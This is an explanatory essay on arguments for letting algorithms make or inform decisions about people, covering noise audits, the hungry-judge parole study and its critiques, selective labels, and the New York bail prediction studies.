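# The "Awful Human" and "Better Together" Arguments for Handing Decisions About People to Machines

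## The two arguments, who makes them and what each assumes

Courts, employers, lenders, universities and government agencies increasingly use statistical models to help make decisions about individuals, and some let the model make the decision. Two arguments for doing so recur in law and policy. The Awful Human Argument is that human decisions are so flawed that machines will decide better. The Better Together Argument is that people decide better with a machine's help than alone.

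Solove and Matsumi (2024) named both arguments and set them out to dispute them in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, an essay for a law school symposium. People who favour a system will rarely use either label with a legislator or manager. They are more likely to ask for a comparison between the tool and the status quo, or to offer the decision-maker more complete information.

Solove and Matsumi confine their criticism to decisions about people, by which they mean decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on an individual. They take this test from the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law. Decisions about prison sentences, jobs, loans and university places qualify. Decisions about running a production line or managing a farm generally do not, though Solove and Matsumi extend their doubts to cases such as the moral choice of how a self-driving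 car should act in an accident. The limit matters because much of the evidence for automation comes from decisions outside it.

Within that limit, Solove and Matsumi argue that both arguments are far too optimistic. In their view, a machine decides differently from an unprejudiced person because it works from what can be counted, which pulls the decision away from emotion, moral judgment and the particulars of a life. Bias often remains, and adding a human supervisor does not fix these problems because people review a machine's output poorly. Solove and Matsumi accept that more use of algorithms could lead to better outcomes, but they object that institutions are moving too eagerly and with too little scepticism. The essay relies on other people's research and reports no experiment of its own, so its claims need testing as much as those of the advocates.

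### The advocates

Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued for automation in government with several co-authors. He and Lavi Ben Dor wrote that machine-learning systems make highly accurate predictions that "often outperform humans in executing important tasks", a line that Solove and Matsumi quote. Machine learning is software that finds patterns in past data, whereas older programs followed rules written by a programmer. In *AI in Adjudication And Administration*, Coglianese and Ben Dor (2021) expected much from such tools if governments manage them responsibly, and reported that they had not yet found fully automated decision-making in American courts or agencies.

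Coglianese and Alicia Lai give the most careful version of the Awful Human Argument in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022). They treat human judgment as another kind of algorithm, one impaired by limited memory, fatigue and racial prejudice, and in groups also by the urge to agree and the temptation to let others do the work. They reply to critics of digital systems that people are also complex, inscrutable and prone to bias, and they want public officials to decide case by case which will work better. The Marshall Project's *In Defense of Risk Assessment Tools* (2017) makes the same comparison, judging the tools against the "very imperfect status quo", and insists that jurisdictions keep evaluating them.

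This is a sound point against a common mistake. Rejecting a model because it errs helps no one if the decision is then left to a judge who errs more often.

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, emphasizes consistency. In *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022), he argues that algorithms eliminate noise, the unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, and can counteract cognitive biases because they rely on statistical predictors rather than mental shortcuts. However, in *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), a lecture published on the Blog of the APA, he says that algorithms that outperform people are "usually not spectacularly superior". He adds that they do better across large populations, but that their predictions about any individual case remain uncertain.

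Orly Lobel, also a law professor, sees equality as the main benefit of automated decisions. In her book *The Equality Machine* (2022), which Solove and Matsumi quote, she calls AI a potential "force for debiasing" that can also detect discrimination early. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) goes further and objects to the legal impulse to require a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in or reviews the machine's decision. She observes that this impulse grows with the stakes, even though significant evidence shows automation working in high-stakes fields. In a summary for the Oxford law faculty's blog, Lobel (2024) proposed frameworks for mandating AI wherever it consistently outperforms people. However, her list of high-stakes fields includes transportation, national security and workplace safety, and success in those fields is weak evidence that automation would work for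 parole decisions.

In a 2017 *New York Times* piece on criminal justice, quoted by Solove and Matsumi, Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and Sandra González-Bailón claimed that "well-designed algorithms can mitigate pernicious problems with unaided human decisions". The word "unaided" points towards the Better Together Argument, in which the judge stays and receives help. The usual reasoning for that argument is that a score is additional information, and more information is better than less. State supreme courts in Wisconsin and Indiana accepted risk scores at sentencing for much the same reason.

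Nearly all these writers concede that badly built systems do harm. Corbett-Davies and his co-authors say that poor design can worsen historical inequalities. Sunstein grants that an algorithm can encode or perpetuate discrimination, either through its inputs or because discrimination has affected the outcome it predicts. Coglianese and Lai call AI tools far from perfect. These writers' arguments therefore depend heavily on qualifiers such as "well-designed" and "properly constructed". A good algorithm is better than a bad judge, but an official buying an algorithm needs a way to tell whether it is good before it has decided thousands of cases.

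Other writers treat the superiority of machines as largely settled. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, describe people who prefer human decision-makers "even though algorithms generally outperform people", and Woods, in *Robophobia*, treats the reluctance to use machines as a harmful prejudice. Algorithms may well outperform people in general across many forecasting tasks, but a bank cannot infer from this whether the model on offer outperforms its own loan officers.

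### How a score becomes a decision

Most of the systems in dispute are built from records of past cases, such as those of defendants whom judges released before trial. Each record holds some facts that the court had at the time, such as age, current charge and previous missed court dates, and one fact about what happened later, such as whether the defendant came back to court. That later fact is the target, the outcome that the builders want the model to predict. A fitting procedure looks for the combination of the earlier facts that best predicts the target across the old cases. The model then applies that combination to a new defendant's facts and produces a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely the predicted outcome is for that person.

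The model can be simple. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms for Criminal Justice Reform*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) describe a bail rubric that uses only the defendant's age and the number of previously missed court dates. They estimate that judges who followed it could demand bail from 30 per cent fewer defendants with no rise in missed hearings. A clerk could calculate the score by hand. At the other extreme, machine-learning models combine large numbers of facts in ways that nobody can easily explain.

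A score by itself decides nothing. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score at which the treatment changes: at or above it the court detains, the lender refuses or the employer discards the application. Once there is a threshold there are two ways to be wrong. A false positive is a person whom the system flags and who would not have done the predicted thing, such as a defendant it marks as likely to miss court who would have turned up. A false negative is a person whom it passes and who then does the predicted thing. ("Positive" here means only that the system raised a flag. For the person concerned it is usually bad news.)

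Suppose 1,000 defendants come before a court and, if released, 200 would miss a hearing and 800 would attend. The figures here are invented, but the pattern is general.

| | Flag at a risk of 40% or more | Flag at a risk of 25% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, would have missed a hearing | 120 | 160 |
| Flagged, would have attended (false positives) | 120 | 200 |
| Not flagged, misses a hearing (false negatives) | 80 | 40 |
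| Not flagged, attends | 680 | 600 |

Moving the threshold from 40 to 25 per cent cuts false negatives from 80 to 40 but adds 80 false positives. Both columns use the same model. No model of human behaviour separates the two groups perfectly, so by moving the threshold the court can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

Where the threshold belongs depends on how bad each error is. Let *A* stand for the harm of detaining someone who would have attended, *B* for the harm of releasing someone who then misses a hearing, and *p* for the person's probability of missing it. Releasing the person carries an expected harm of *pB*, and detaining carries (1 − *p*)*A*. Detention does less harm when *pB* is larger than (1 − *p*)*A*, which is to say when *p* is larger than *A*/(*A* + *B*). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is one half. A court that sets it at 25 per cent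 has in effect judged a missed hearing three times as harmful as a needless detention, whether or not anyone in the building ever said so. (The rule also assumes that the scores are accurate as probabilities, so that of the people with a score of 25 per cent about a quarter really would miss a hearing.)

No quantity of past records will supply *A* and *B*. The two camps are closer on this point than their titles suggest. Solove and Matsumi observe that an algorithm can try to predict reoffending but cannot settle how much reoffending should count in a sentence. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, likewise insist that an agency must state any tradeoff between values mathematically, and that it needs direction from statute and the public to do so. They expect that agencies can often do this, whereas Solove and Matsumi doubt that the goals of such decisions are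 settled enough for anyone to write down.

### The six premises

Neither argument gets from its starting point to its conclusion in one step. Written out, the steps are these.

1. People decide badly. Their decisions in the cases at issue contain enough error, prejudice or inconsistency to matter.
2. The machine does better on the same cases. A good record on easier cases, or on different people, does not count.
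3. The machine's score measures what the decision is for. A model may predict arrests very well when the court's concern is crime, and the two are not the same.
4. Nothing that the decision needs disappears when discretion goes. Discretion is the freedom to respond to a reason that nobody put in the form.
5. The machine's remaining errors are no more unfair, and no more widespread, than the human errors they replace.
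6. People use the machine's advice well. Only the Better Together Argument needs this one: they follow good advice, and they depart from it when it is wrong.

The Awful Human Argument depends on the first five assumptions. The Better Together Argument also needs the sixth, but needs only a weaker form of the second. An adviser who is worse than the judge overall may still help if the adviser notices things the judge misses and the judge can tell when to listen. The conclusion is also weaker, because a judge with a score may do better than a judge without one but still worse than the score alone. In that case the argument is true as stated, but an advocate of full automation will ask why the judge is needed.

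The two arguments are also in tension. The first portrays people as biased, tired and inconsistent, while the second relies on these same people to decide when to trust the machine. Solove and Matsumi argue that awful humans produce awful results, "whether alone or combined with a machine". An advocate can reply that people who are poor at weighing twenty facts may still be good at spotting a wrong name on a file. That may be true, but it is a claim about a different skill and needs its own evidence.

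Several of the premises appear in the advocates' own advice. Coglianese and Lai tell administrators not to automate unless four preconditions hold: adequate resources, a goal precise enough to state mathematically, sufficient data, and a match between the people in the data and those the system will be used to judge. They then ask whether the system would perform the task better than the present arrangement, whether it would disproportionately harm some of the people it affects, and how its errors would affect society at large. These conditions and questions cover the second and fifth premises and much of the third. Coglianese and Lai also note that tools that only inform a human decision are less likely to cause controversy or end up in court, but this leaves open whether officials use the information well.

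The critics' more radical objection is that the comparison between humans and machines is itself misleading. Solove and Matsumi say it is like comparing apples with oranges, while the advocates imagine they are comparing rotten apples with fresh ones. The objection goes too far if it means that the two can't be compared at all, since a court has to use one or the other and will want grounds for its choice. It is stronger as a warning about the third and fourth premises, because a machine can easily score better than a person on a measure that leaves out much of what the decision was supposed to do.

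### What the first premise can and cannot show

Advocates spend much of their effort on the first premise. Coglianese's report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, lists ten individual human failings before it turns to the failings of groups. *Assessing Automated Administration* begins with disasters: the American response to the coronavirus pandemic, the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger and the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Coglianese and Lai add that they do not necessarily claim that AI would have prevented any of these. This honest disclaimer considerably weakens the examples. None of the three was a decision about a person in the sense that matters here, and none came with a large stock of similar past cases for a model to learn from. A few paragraphs later they nevertheless write that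 the limits of human judgment "almost singlehandedly make the case for governmental use of AI tools".

Human error rates alone cannot show that a machine would do better. Suppose that a parole board gets 30 cases in every 100 wrong. A model that gets 20 wrong would be an improvement, and a model that gets 40 wrong would make things worse. The board's error rate is the same in both cases, so we cannot use it to work out which model we have. The first premise, that people decide badly, is not necessary to the conclusion, because a machine might outperform a board that was already very good. The premise does show how much room there is for improvement, which is a reason to look for something better.

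The first premise sometimes counts against the machine. A model that learns from past human decisions, such as a firm's managers' choices of whom to hire, treats those decisions as correct, so the worse the managers' decisions were, the worse its examples are. Coglianese and Lai acknowledge the danger of data that already contains human bias. That danger is less direct when the model predicts an event that a court can observe, such as a missed hearing, than when it predicts somebody's earlier opinion. Anyone who argues for using a machine because human decisions are awful should therefore expect to be asked whether the model learned from those decisions.

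Both arguments also tend to leave out the option of improving the human procedure. In The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), a short version of their case, Coglianese and Lai write that agencies must choose between a status quo of human algorithms and a future of digital ones. But the status quo is only one way people might decide. In *Assessing Automated Administration* they mention training and overseeing human decision-makers, but dismiss it in a sentence as potentially "costly or ineffective (or both)", without citing a study of its cost or effectiveness. So even if all the premises hold, they show only that the machine beats people as they now work, not that it would beat the same people with more time, clearer criteria or a second reader.

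In bail decisions, for example, Corbett-Davies and Goel describe judges who rely on intuition after short meetings with defendants, often by video link. Some of these judges are more than twice as likely as others to demand bail. Corbett-Davies and Goel offer this as a reason to introduce risk scores, and it may be a good one. It is equally a reason to try longer hearings, or a written list of what should count, and then see how much of the variation remains. The two remedies overlap, since judges could apply the two-fact rubric for bail themselves as a rule.

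The advocates' best reply is cost. Coglianese and Lai cite the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, which in early 2022 had a backlog of as many as 35 million returns and planned to hire up to 10,000 people to clear it. They add that correcting one common algorithm may be easier than retraining a large workforce. This argument is persuasive for routine decisions made in the millions. It is much weaker for sentencing or parole, where there are fewer cases, each one matters a great deal, and an extra hour of a judge's time is minor compared with a year in prison. Some remedies also change what happens after the decision, without changing who makes it or how. Corbett-Davies and Goel, for example, suggest text reminders and transport vouchers for defendants who might otherwise miss their hearings.

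## Measuring how badly people decide

People can decide badly in two ways. If the judges of a court all sentence about a year too heavily, the court has a bias, meaning an average error in one direction. If their sentences scatter widely around the right one, it has noise. Statisticians have a standard way of adding the two together, but a formula can score better than people on this measure and still treat everybody badly.

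### Adding bias to noise

The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between each judgment and the right answer. Squaring makes an error of two years count four times as much as an error of one year, and it stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling out.

Write *t* for the right answer, *x* for a single judgment and *m* for the average judgment. The gap *x* − *t* is the sum of two parts, *x* − *m* and *m* − *t*. When we square that sum and average it over all the judgments, the cross term disappears, because the deviations from an average always add up to zero. What remains is

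mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where the bias is *m* − *t* and the noise is the standard deviation of the judgments, a measure of how far they typically fall from their own average.

Suppose the right sentence for some offence is 5 years. Judges who hear the case impose 5.5 years on average, with a standard deviation of 2 years. A formula always gives 6.5 years.

| | Average sentence | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
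|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 5.5 years | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Formula | 6.5 years | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Average of two judges | 5.5 years | 0.25 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Average of three judges | 5.5 years | 0.25 | 1.33 | 1.58 |

The formula has a much lower mean squared error than the single judge, yet every defendant it sentences serves 18 months too long. Over 100 defendants, the judges impose a total of 50 years more prison than they should, and the formula imposes 150 years more. This does not make the measure wrong, because if the judges' sentences follow a bell curve, about three defendants in ten get more than 6.5 years from them and would be better off with the formula. But mean squared error treats a year too many in prison as being as bad as a year too few, and many people would not accept that. The formula's large advantage also depends on squaring the errors. If we average the errors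 in years instead, the gap almost closes, to about 1.65 years for the judges and 1.5 for the formula.

Because the error is constant, an advocate could make the formula perfect by subtracting 18 months from its result. But we know the size of the error only because we stipulated the right sentence at the start. A real court doesn't know the right sentence, so it can't calculate how much to subtract.

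The last two rows show that noise can be reduced without a machine. When judges reach their sentences independently, averaging two sentences halves the squared noise, which in this example is enough to match the formula. Averaging three does better than the formula. Using several judges is expensive, however, and does nothing about bias.

### How to run a noise audit

An organisation can measure its noise without knowing the right answers, because it only needs to see how much its own people disagree about the same case. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this a noise audit in their book *Noise* (2021). The organisation writes a set of realistic but fictional cases and gives the same set to many of the people who normally decide such cases. They answer separately and anonymously. Before anyone sees the results, the executives write down how much variation they expect.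 The auditors then calculate the actual variation.

The book's best-known audit took place at an insurance company. It covered 48 underwriters, the employees who set the price of a policy, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem*. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference between their prices for identical policies was 55 per cent, and claims adjusters looking at identical claims differed by 43 per cent. Two quotes of $9,500 and $16,700, for example, differ by 55 per cent of their average. Asked what difference they would expect, 828 senior executives in various industries gave a median answer of 10 per cent.

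The errors also don't cancel out. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, Kahneman argues that an insurer may lose money on a policy if it quotes too low and may lose the customer if it quotes too high, so the losses add up. The point is even stronger in court, because a defendant who serves two years too many gains nothing when another serves two years too few.

But the audit estimates only the second term in the formula, so underwriters who all charged half the proper price would get a perfect score. It also relies on everyone wanting the same thing from the judgment, which is a fair assumption for an insurer's prices but a much less safe one for punishment.

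Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an exercise in which 208 criminal judges recommended punishments for the same 16 fictional cases. The judges all agreed on imprisonment in only three cases. In one case, the average recommendation was 1.1 years in prison, but one judge recommended 15 years.

The book divides such variation by its source. One judge may be generally stricter than colleagues, which is level noise. Another may be strict about drugs and lenient about theft, a stable pattern particular to that judge. The same judge may also treat the same case differently on a different day, which is occasion noise. An auditor can detect occasion noise by including the same case twice without telling the judge. It is the hardest kind to defend, since a judge can hardly justify both decisions on principle. The book tentatively estimates that occasion noise is often only a small share of the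 total.

### What researchers have found about judges

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on judges and risk assessment. In some of these studies, called vignette experiments, researchers give judges or jurors a written case and randomly vary one detail between groups. If the groups decide differently, that detail must be the cause. Researchers detect hiring discrimination the same way, by sending employers fictitious job applications. Vignette experiments have found anchoring, where a number the judge happens to see first pulls the decision towards it, and framing, where rewording the same facts changes the decision. They have also found hindsight bias and base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common something is in general.

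Psychologists call all of these cognitive biases, but they do not always produce statistical bias. Anchoring raises all sentences if every prosecutor opens with a high demand, which is bias, but scatters them if some prosecutors open high and others low, which is noise.

The review names these effects without giving their sizes. It shows that judges are susceptible to them, but a legislator could not learn from it how many months anchoring adds to a sentence or how many decisions would have gone the other way. A judge reading a short vignette also lacks much of what a hearing provides, including lawyers with a strong incentive to challenge a misleading number.

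Real cases can fill part of the gap when a court assigns them at random. Over many cases, each judge then receives roughly the same mixture, so large differences in outcomes must come from the judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that studies of randomly assigned asylum and immigration cases found extreme variation between judges. They also cite evidence of the gambler's fallacy, in which a judge who has just decided one way is more likely to decide the next case the other way, as if the two were connected.

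Judges' accounts of how they decide can also be unreliable. In a 1975 study that the review describes, judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. The bail rubric that Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend also has two factors. Such a simple rule is a problem only if its factors do not predict anything or a defendant cannot find out what they are.

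### The meal-break study

The finding that comes up most often in this debate is the "hungry judge" effect, in which a prisoner's freedom seems to depend on whether the judge has eaten recently. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, observes that writers on AI in law invoke it to answer worries about biased machines, although its validity is doubtful. The effect is appealing as an argument because no theory of punishment could justify it.

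*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers 1,112 rulings made by eight experienced Israeli judges on 50 days. Most were on requests for parole, and each took about six minutes. Two food breaks split the day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 per cent to nearly zero during each session, and returned to about 65 per cent after a food break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is, but they did not test fatigue or hunger directly. Almost half of the unfavourable rulings were postponements rather than final refusals.

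The conclusion holds only if the order of cases is unrelated to their merits. Danziger and colleagues wrote that the order depended, with rare exceptions, on when the prisoner's lawyer arrived, and that judges chose their breaks without knowing which cases came next. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, examined 227 further decisions and interviewed lawyers, a judge and others involved. They heard that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners succeeded 15 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for prisoners with a lawyer. Even an alert judge would therefore seem to grow harsher as the session went on.

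This is a serious objection, but it does not explain the whole pattern. On those figures, if a session opened with only represented prisoners and closed with only unrepresented ones, the rate of favourable rulings would fall from 35 to 15 per cent, whereas the observed rate fell from 65 per cent to zero.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, used simulations to argue that the original study overestimated the effect. Collins explains the mechanism in *The "effect is too large" heuristic*. Favourable rulings take longer (7.4 minutes against 5.2 in the original data), so a judge who expects a long case next may sensibly stop for lunch first, which leaves short cases, mostly refusals, at the end of the session. This explanation requires judges to have some idea how long the next case will take, and Danziger and colleagues say the judges received no details in advance.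 In Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges*, the psychologist Daniël Lakens goes further and argues that the effect is too large for any psychological mechanism to have caused it, so nobody should use it in policy. An implausibly large effect is a good reason to look for another cause, but it doesn't show what that cause is.

Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) returned to the same setting with new data in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*. Two of the four authors had worked on the original study. In 804 rulings, the chance of parole fell from about 60 per cent to about 30 per cent as the session went on, a much smaller drop than in 2011. The drop remained when they took account of whether the prisoner had a lawyer, and they found little sign that judges were planning their breaks as Glöckner supposed. Unlike in the earlier account, officials told them that the prison service set the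 order of cases at random, with some disruption when vans or lawyers arrived late. The paper is a discussion paper, which its publisher describes as provisional.

Case order probably did affect this parole board's decisions, by closer to 30 percentage points than 65, but the reason is still unknown. It would be rash to assume the same of other courts. Meier and colleagues themselves cite research on asylum judges that found the opposite pattern, with applicants heard earlier in the day doing worse. If tiredness is the problem, they point to compulsory breaks as a much cheaper remedy than software.

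### When disagreement is not error

Most differences between judges are harder to interpret than a slump before lunch. In the bail example, two judges could agree exactly about how likely each of the 1,000 defendants is to miss court and still make different decisions. A lenient judge who detains anyone with a risk of 40 per cent or more would detain 240 people, while a strict judge who detains at 25 per cent or more would detain 360. The result for 120 defendants would then depend entirely on who hears the case, and a noise audit would count all 120 as noise.

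Neither judge has made bad predictions. By detaining those 120 people, the strict judge prevents 40 missed hearings but also locks up 80 people who would have attended. Whether that is worth doing depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say that ideology can likewise amount to a preference for one type of error over the other. They add that it can also distort how judges read the evidence, so a difference in values may lead to factual mistakes.

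An auditor can try to separate mistakes from differences in values by asking each judge for an estimate of the risk as well as a decision. If the judges give the same estimate but decide differently, they disagree about values, but if their estimates differ, at least one estimate is wrong. Researchers studying real bail decisions have to infer the estimates, and one analysis in the review concludes that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

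Sunstein treats variation as a defect whatever its source. He writes that algorithms "prevent unequal treatment and reduce errors", and his co-author Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that judges should be interchangeable and give the same sentence in the same case. Solove and Matsumi reply that a sentence has no single correct length, because the correct length depends on one's theory of punishment. They argue that inconsistent decisions may reflect differing values in society or ambivalence about an issue. They add that inconsistency can reduce the harm done by a bias, which is greater when every decision leans the same way.

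Solove and Matsumi are right that someone must choose the values before consistency is worth much. If there is no agreed right sentence, there is no *t* in the formula, and nobody can calculate a mean squared error. But their argument works better for a society than for a defendant. A country may be divided over how to punish burglary, but that hardly justifies one burglar serving three years more than another because he was assigned a stricter judge. The division is a reason for a legislature to debate the question in public.

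The two sides are also closer than these statements suggest. *Noise*, which Sunstein co-wrote, warns against always aiming for zero noise, since rules can discard what individual judges know and make them feel like cogs. It gives the example of the American federal sentencing guidelines, which reduced noise but did not remain binding.

### What to ask about the present deciders

A legislator who hears that current judges, managers or loan officers decide badly should first ask what their decisions were compared with. If the comparison was with a recorded event, such as a missed hearing, the claim may be about error. If it was only with one another's decisions, the claim is about variation, and the legislator should then ask how much of that variation appears when the same person sees the same case twice. That inconsistency is hard to excuse, but the rest of the variation may reflect a dispute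 about values, which adopting a formula would settle without a vote.

It also matters whose decisions the researchers studied. A finding about Israeli parole boards or insurance underwriters is a reason to audit the local court or office, but it can't replace that audit, which needs only a few invented case files and some staff time. Evidence from real cases is more reliable if chance decided who heard them, because a judge who receives the hardest cases will look harsh for that reason alone. A study should report the size and direction of the fault in units that matter to the person concerned, such as months in prison or wrongly refused loans. It should also report how much of the fault remained after any attempt to improve the human procedure.

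## Comparing the machine with people on the same cases

The second premise is that the machine does better than people on the same cases. Psychologists have tested this for more than seventy years, and formulas have usually done at least as well as trained people. The premise is harder to test in court because nobody finds out how a detained defendant would have behaved if released.

### Formulas against trained people

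The psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early tests in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In each test, trained people and a formula made predictions about the same individuals, such as whether they would succeed in training or reoffend on parole, and researchers compared both sets of predictions with what happened. In one study, college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades after interviewing them and reading their test results. A formula that used only school rank and one aptitude test did at least as well. The formula matched or beat the people in all but one of the about 20 studies Meehl found.

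*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared people's predictions about health and behaviour with those of formulas. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. They were clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while people were clearly better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Experienced people did no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones, and people did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from an interview.

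This is a good reason not to assume that experience beats a formula. Even if the two do equally well, the formula is the better choice if it costs less to run. But formulas clearly did better than people in fewer than half of the studies, so a buyer still has to test the particular product.

The college study also had an advantage over studies of courts. The counsellors wrote down their predictions, and the college later recorded a grade for every student who completed the year. In court studies, researchers have to guess the judge's prediction from the decision, and they can learn the outcome only if the judge released the defendant.

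### The outcomes nobody sees

Suppose a judge hears 100 bail cases and releases 70 defendants. Of those 70, 14 miss a hearing, a failure rate of 20 per cent. A court that followed a vendor's model would also release 70, but not all the same people.

| | Defendants | Missed a hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Released by both judge and model | 60 | 9 |
| Released by the judge only | 10 | 5 |
| Released by the model only | 10 | Unknown |
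| Detained by both | 20 | Unknown |

The comparison depends on the ten people whom only the model would release. The model's failure rate could be anywhere from 12.9 per cent (9 out of 70), if all ten would have attended their hearings, to 27.1 per cent (19 out of 70), if all ten would have missed one. The judge's rate of 20 per cent falls within that range, so the court's records are not enough to tell which is better. The model does better only if fewer than five of the ten would have missed a hearing.

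This is called the selective labels problem, because outcomes are seen only for people who received one decision. A common shortcut is to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded facts. If those released defendants missed hearings 15 per cent of the time, the model's estimated failure rate would be 15 per cent, and the vendor could advertise a quarter fewer missed hearings. But the judge met the defendants, so she had information that the model lacked. If she detained those ten because they had talked in court about leaving the state, they are a worse risk than the released defendants with the same records, but if she detained them because they looked sullen, the released defendants may be a fair guide.

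The example keeps the number of releases at 70 because a model that released only 50 people would probably produce fewer missed hearings even if it chose no better than the judge. Any comparison of failure rates has to hold the release rate constant. Otherwise, a vendor can make a tool look accurate by having it release fewer people.

### When the judge wants something else

Even when every outcome is known, a judge may look mistaken because she has aims that the researcher did not take into account. Economists call this the omitted-payoff problem.

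A judge is deciding whether to detain two defendants. One has a 60 per cent risk of missing court and is the only carer for two small children. The other has a 55 per cent risk and no dependants. The judge regards detaining the carer needlessly as three times as harmful as a missed hearing, so by the rule *A*/(*A* + *B*) her threshold for detaining the carer is 75 per cent. She regards the two harms as equal for the other defendant, so that threshold is 50 per cent. She therefore releases the carer and detains the other defendant. She may have estimated both risks perfectly, but a researcher who counts only missed hearings will call this an error, because swapping the two decisions would slightly reduce the expected number.

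The problem is worse in sentencing, where judges also consider retribution and deterrence. It is smaller in bail decisions, where the law usually gives judges a narrower task. This is one reason the most influential comparison of judges with a machine concerns bail.

### The New York bail study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, about 758,000 of which involved a decision on pretrial release. They trained a machine-learning model on the records of released defendants. The model consisted of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the trees before it.

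To deal with selective labels, they used differences between judges. Within the same courtroom and shift, chance more or less determined which judge heard a case, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose that two judges each receive 100 such defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss a hearing, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 do. A researcher can use the model to pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 for detention. If six of those ten had missed a hearing, the remaining 80 include 12 who missed one, compared with the strict judge's 15. The researcher knows the outcomes for all 90 because the lenient judge released them.

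However, the lenient judge chose the first ten people to detain, perhaps using something she noticed in court. The improvement therefore comes from that judge and the model together. There were no outcomes to look up for defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, so Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about how much riskier these people might be than their records suggested.

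In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, crime fell by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail fell by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. A court could have either gain in full or some of each. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that "crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court, so the first figure does not mean a quarter fewer robberies. Kleinberg and colleagues do report reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and say that the gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

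The figures are simulated, since no judge in the study received a score. They show what might have happened if the court had followed the model every time and everyone else had behaved as before. In practice, judges can override a score, and a large increase in releases might change how defendants behave or how the police work.

The study also shows where judges go wrong. The extra people whom stricter judges jailed came from across the whole range of predicted risk. If stricter judges simply had a lower threshold for jailing, these people would have been the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious.

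Kleinberg and colleagues then trained a second model to imitate the judges' decisions instead of predicting missed hearings, and it still reduced crime more than the judges did. The imitation keeps a judge's general policy but drops much of the variation from one case to the next. So some of the machine's advantage probably comes from consistency, which a court could also pursue with a written rule.

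### Which judges make mistakes

Kleinberg and colleagues compared the model with all the judges pooled together. The economist Ashesh Rambachan argues that this requires strong assumptions, including that every judge has the same preferences and private information. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) presents a test that examines each judge separately. The earlier estimate that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes comes from this paper.

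The test identifies decisions that no set of preferences could explain. Take defendants of the same race and age group, and suppose that the judge's aims do not distinguish between them in any other way. Suppose also that half of the high-risk defendants she released missed court. Nobody can observe what the low-risk defendants she detained would have done, but the records of more lenient judges imply that at most 30 per cent would have missed court. If she was willing to accept the first group's risk, she should have released the second group too, and if she was not, she should have detained the first. Extra information from the courtroom cannot justify her decisions either, because the people she released missed court more often than the people she detained would have.

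*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) applied the test to the city's 25 busiest judges, each of whom had heard at least 5,000 cases. At least five failed it. These judges distinguished too little between low-risk and high-risk defendants. Five is a minimum, so the other 20 judges did not necessarily predict well.

It also depends on the assumption about the judge's aims. In the example of the carer, family circumstances made detention more harmful, and they might also make someone more likely to miss court. If the file does not mention the children, a researcher could wrongly conclude that a judge who was concerned about them had predicted badly. Rambachan and Ludwig repeated the test under several assumptions about which recorded facts might matter to judges in their own right, and the finding held, but those assumptions could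 not cover unrecorded facts. New York changed its bail law substantially in 2019, so the estimate may not describe its judges now.

The most useful result for a legislator concerns what to do about the mistakes. In an earlier draft, Rambachan (2022) simulated replacing the mistaken judges' decisions only for defendants with very low or very high predicted risk. Under a range of views about how to weigh missed hearings against detention, this never made things worse and sometimes made them better, by up to 20 per cent on a measure that combined the two. Replacing these judges entirely had mixed effects, and under some views the result was up to 25 per cent worse than leaving them alone. (Both figures assume the least favourable possibility for the outcomes that nobody saw.)

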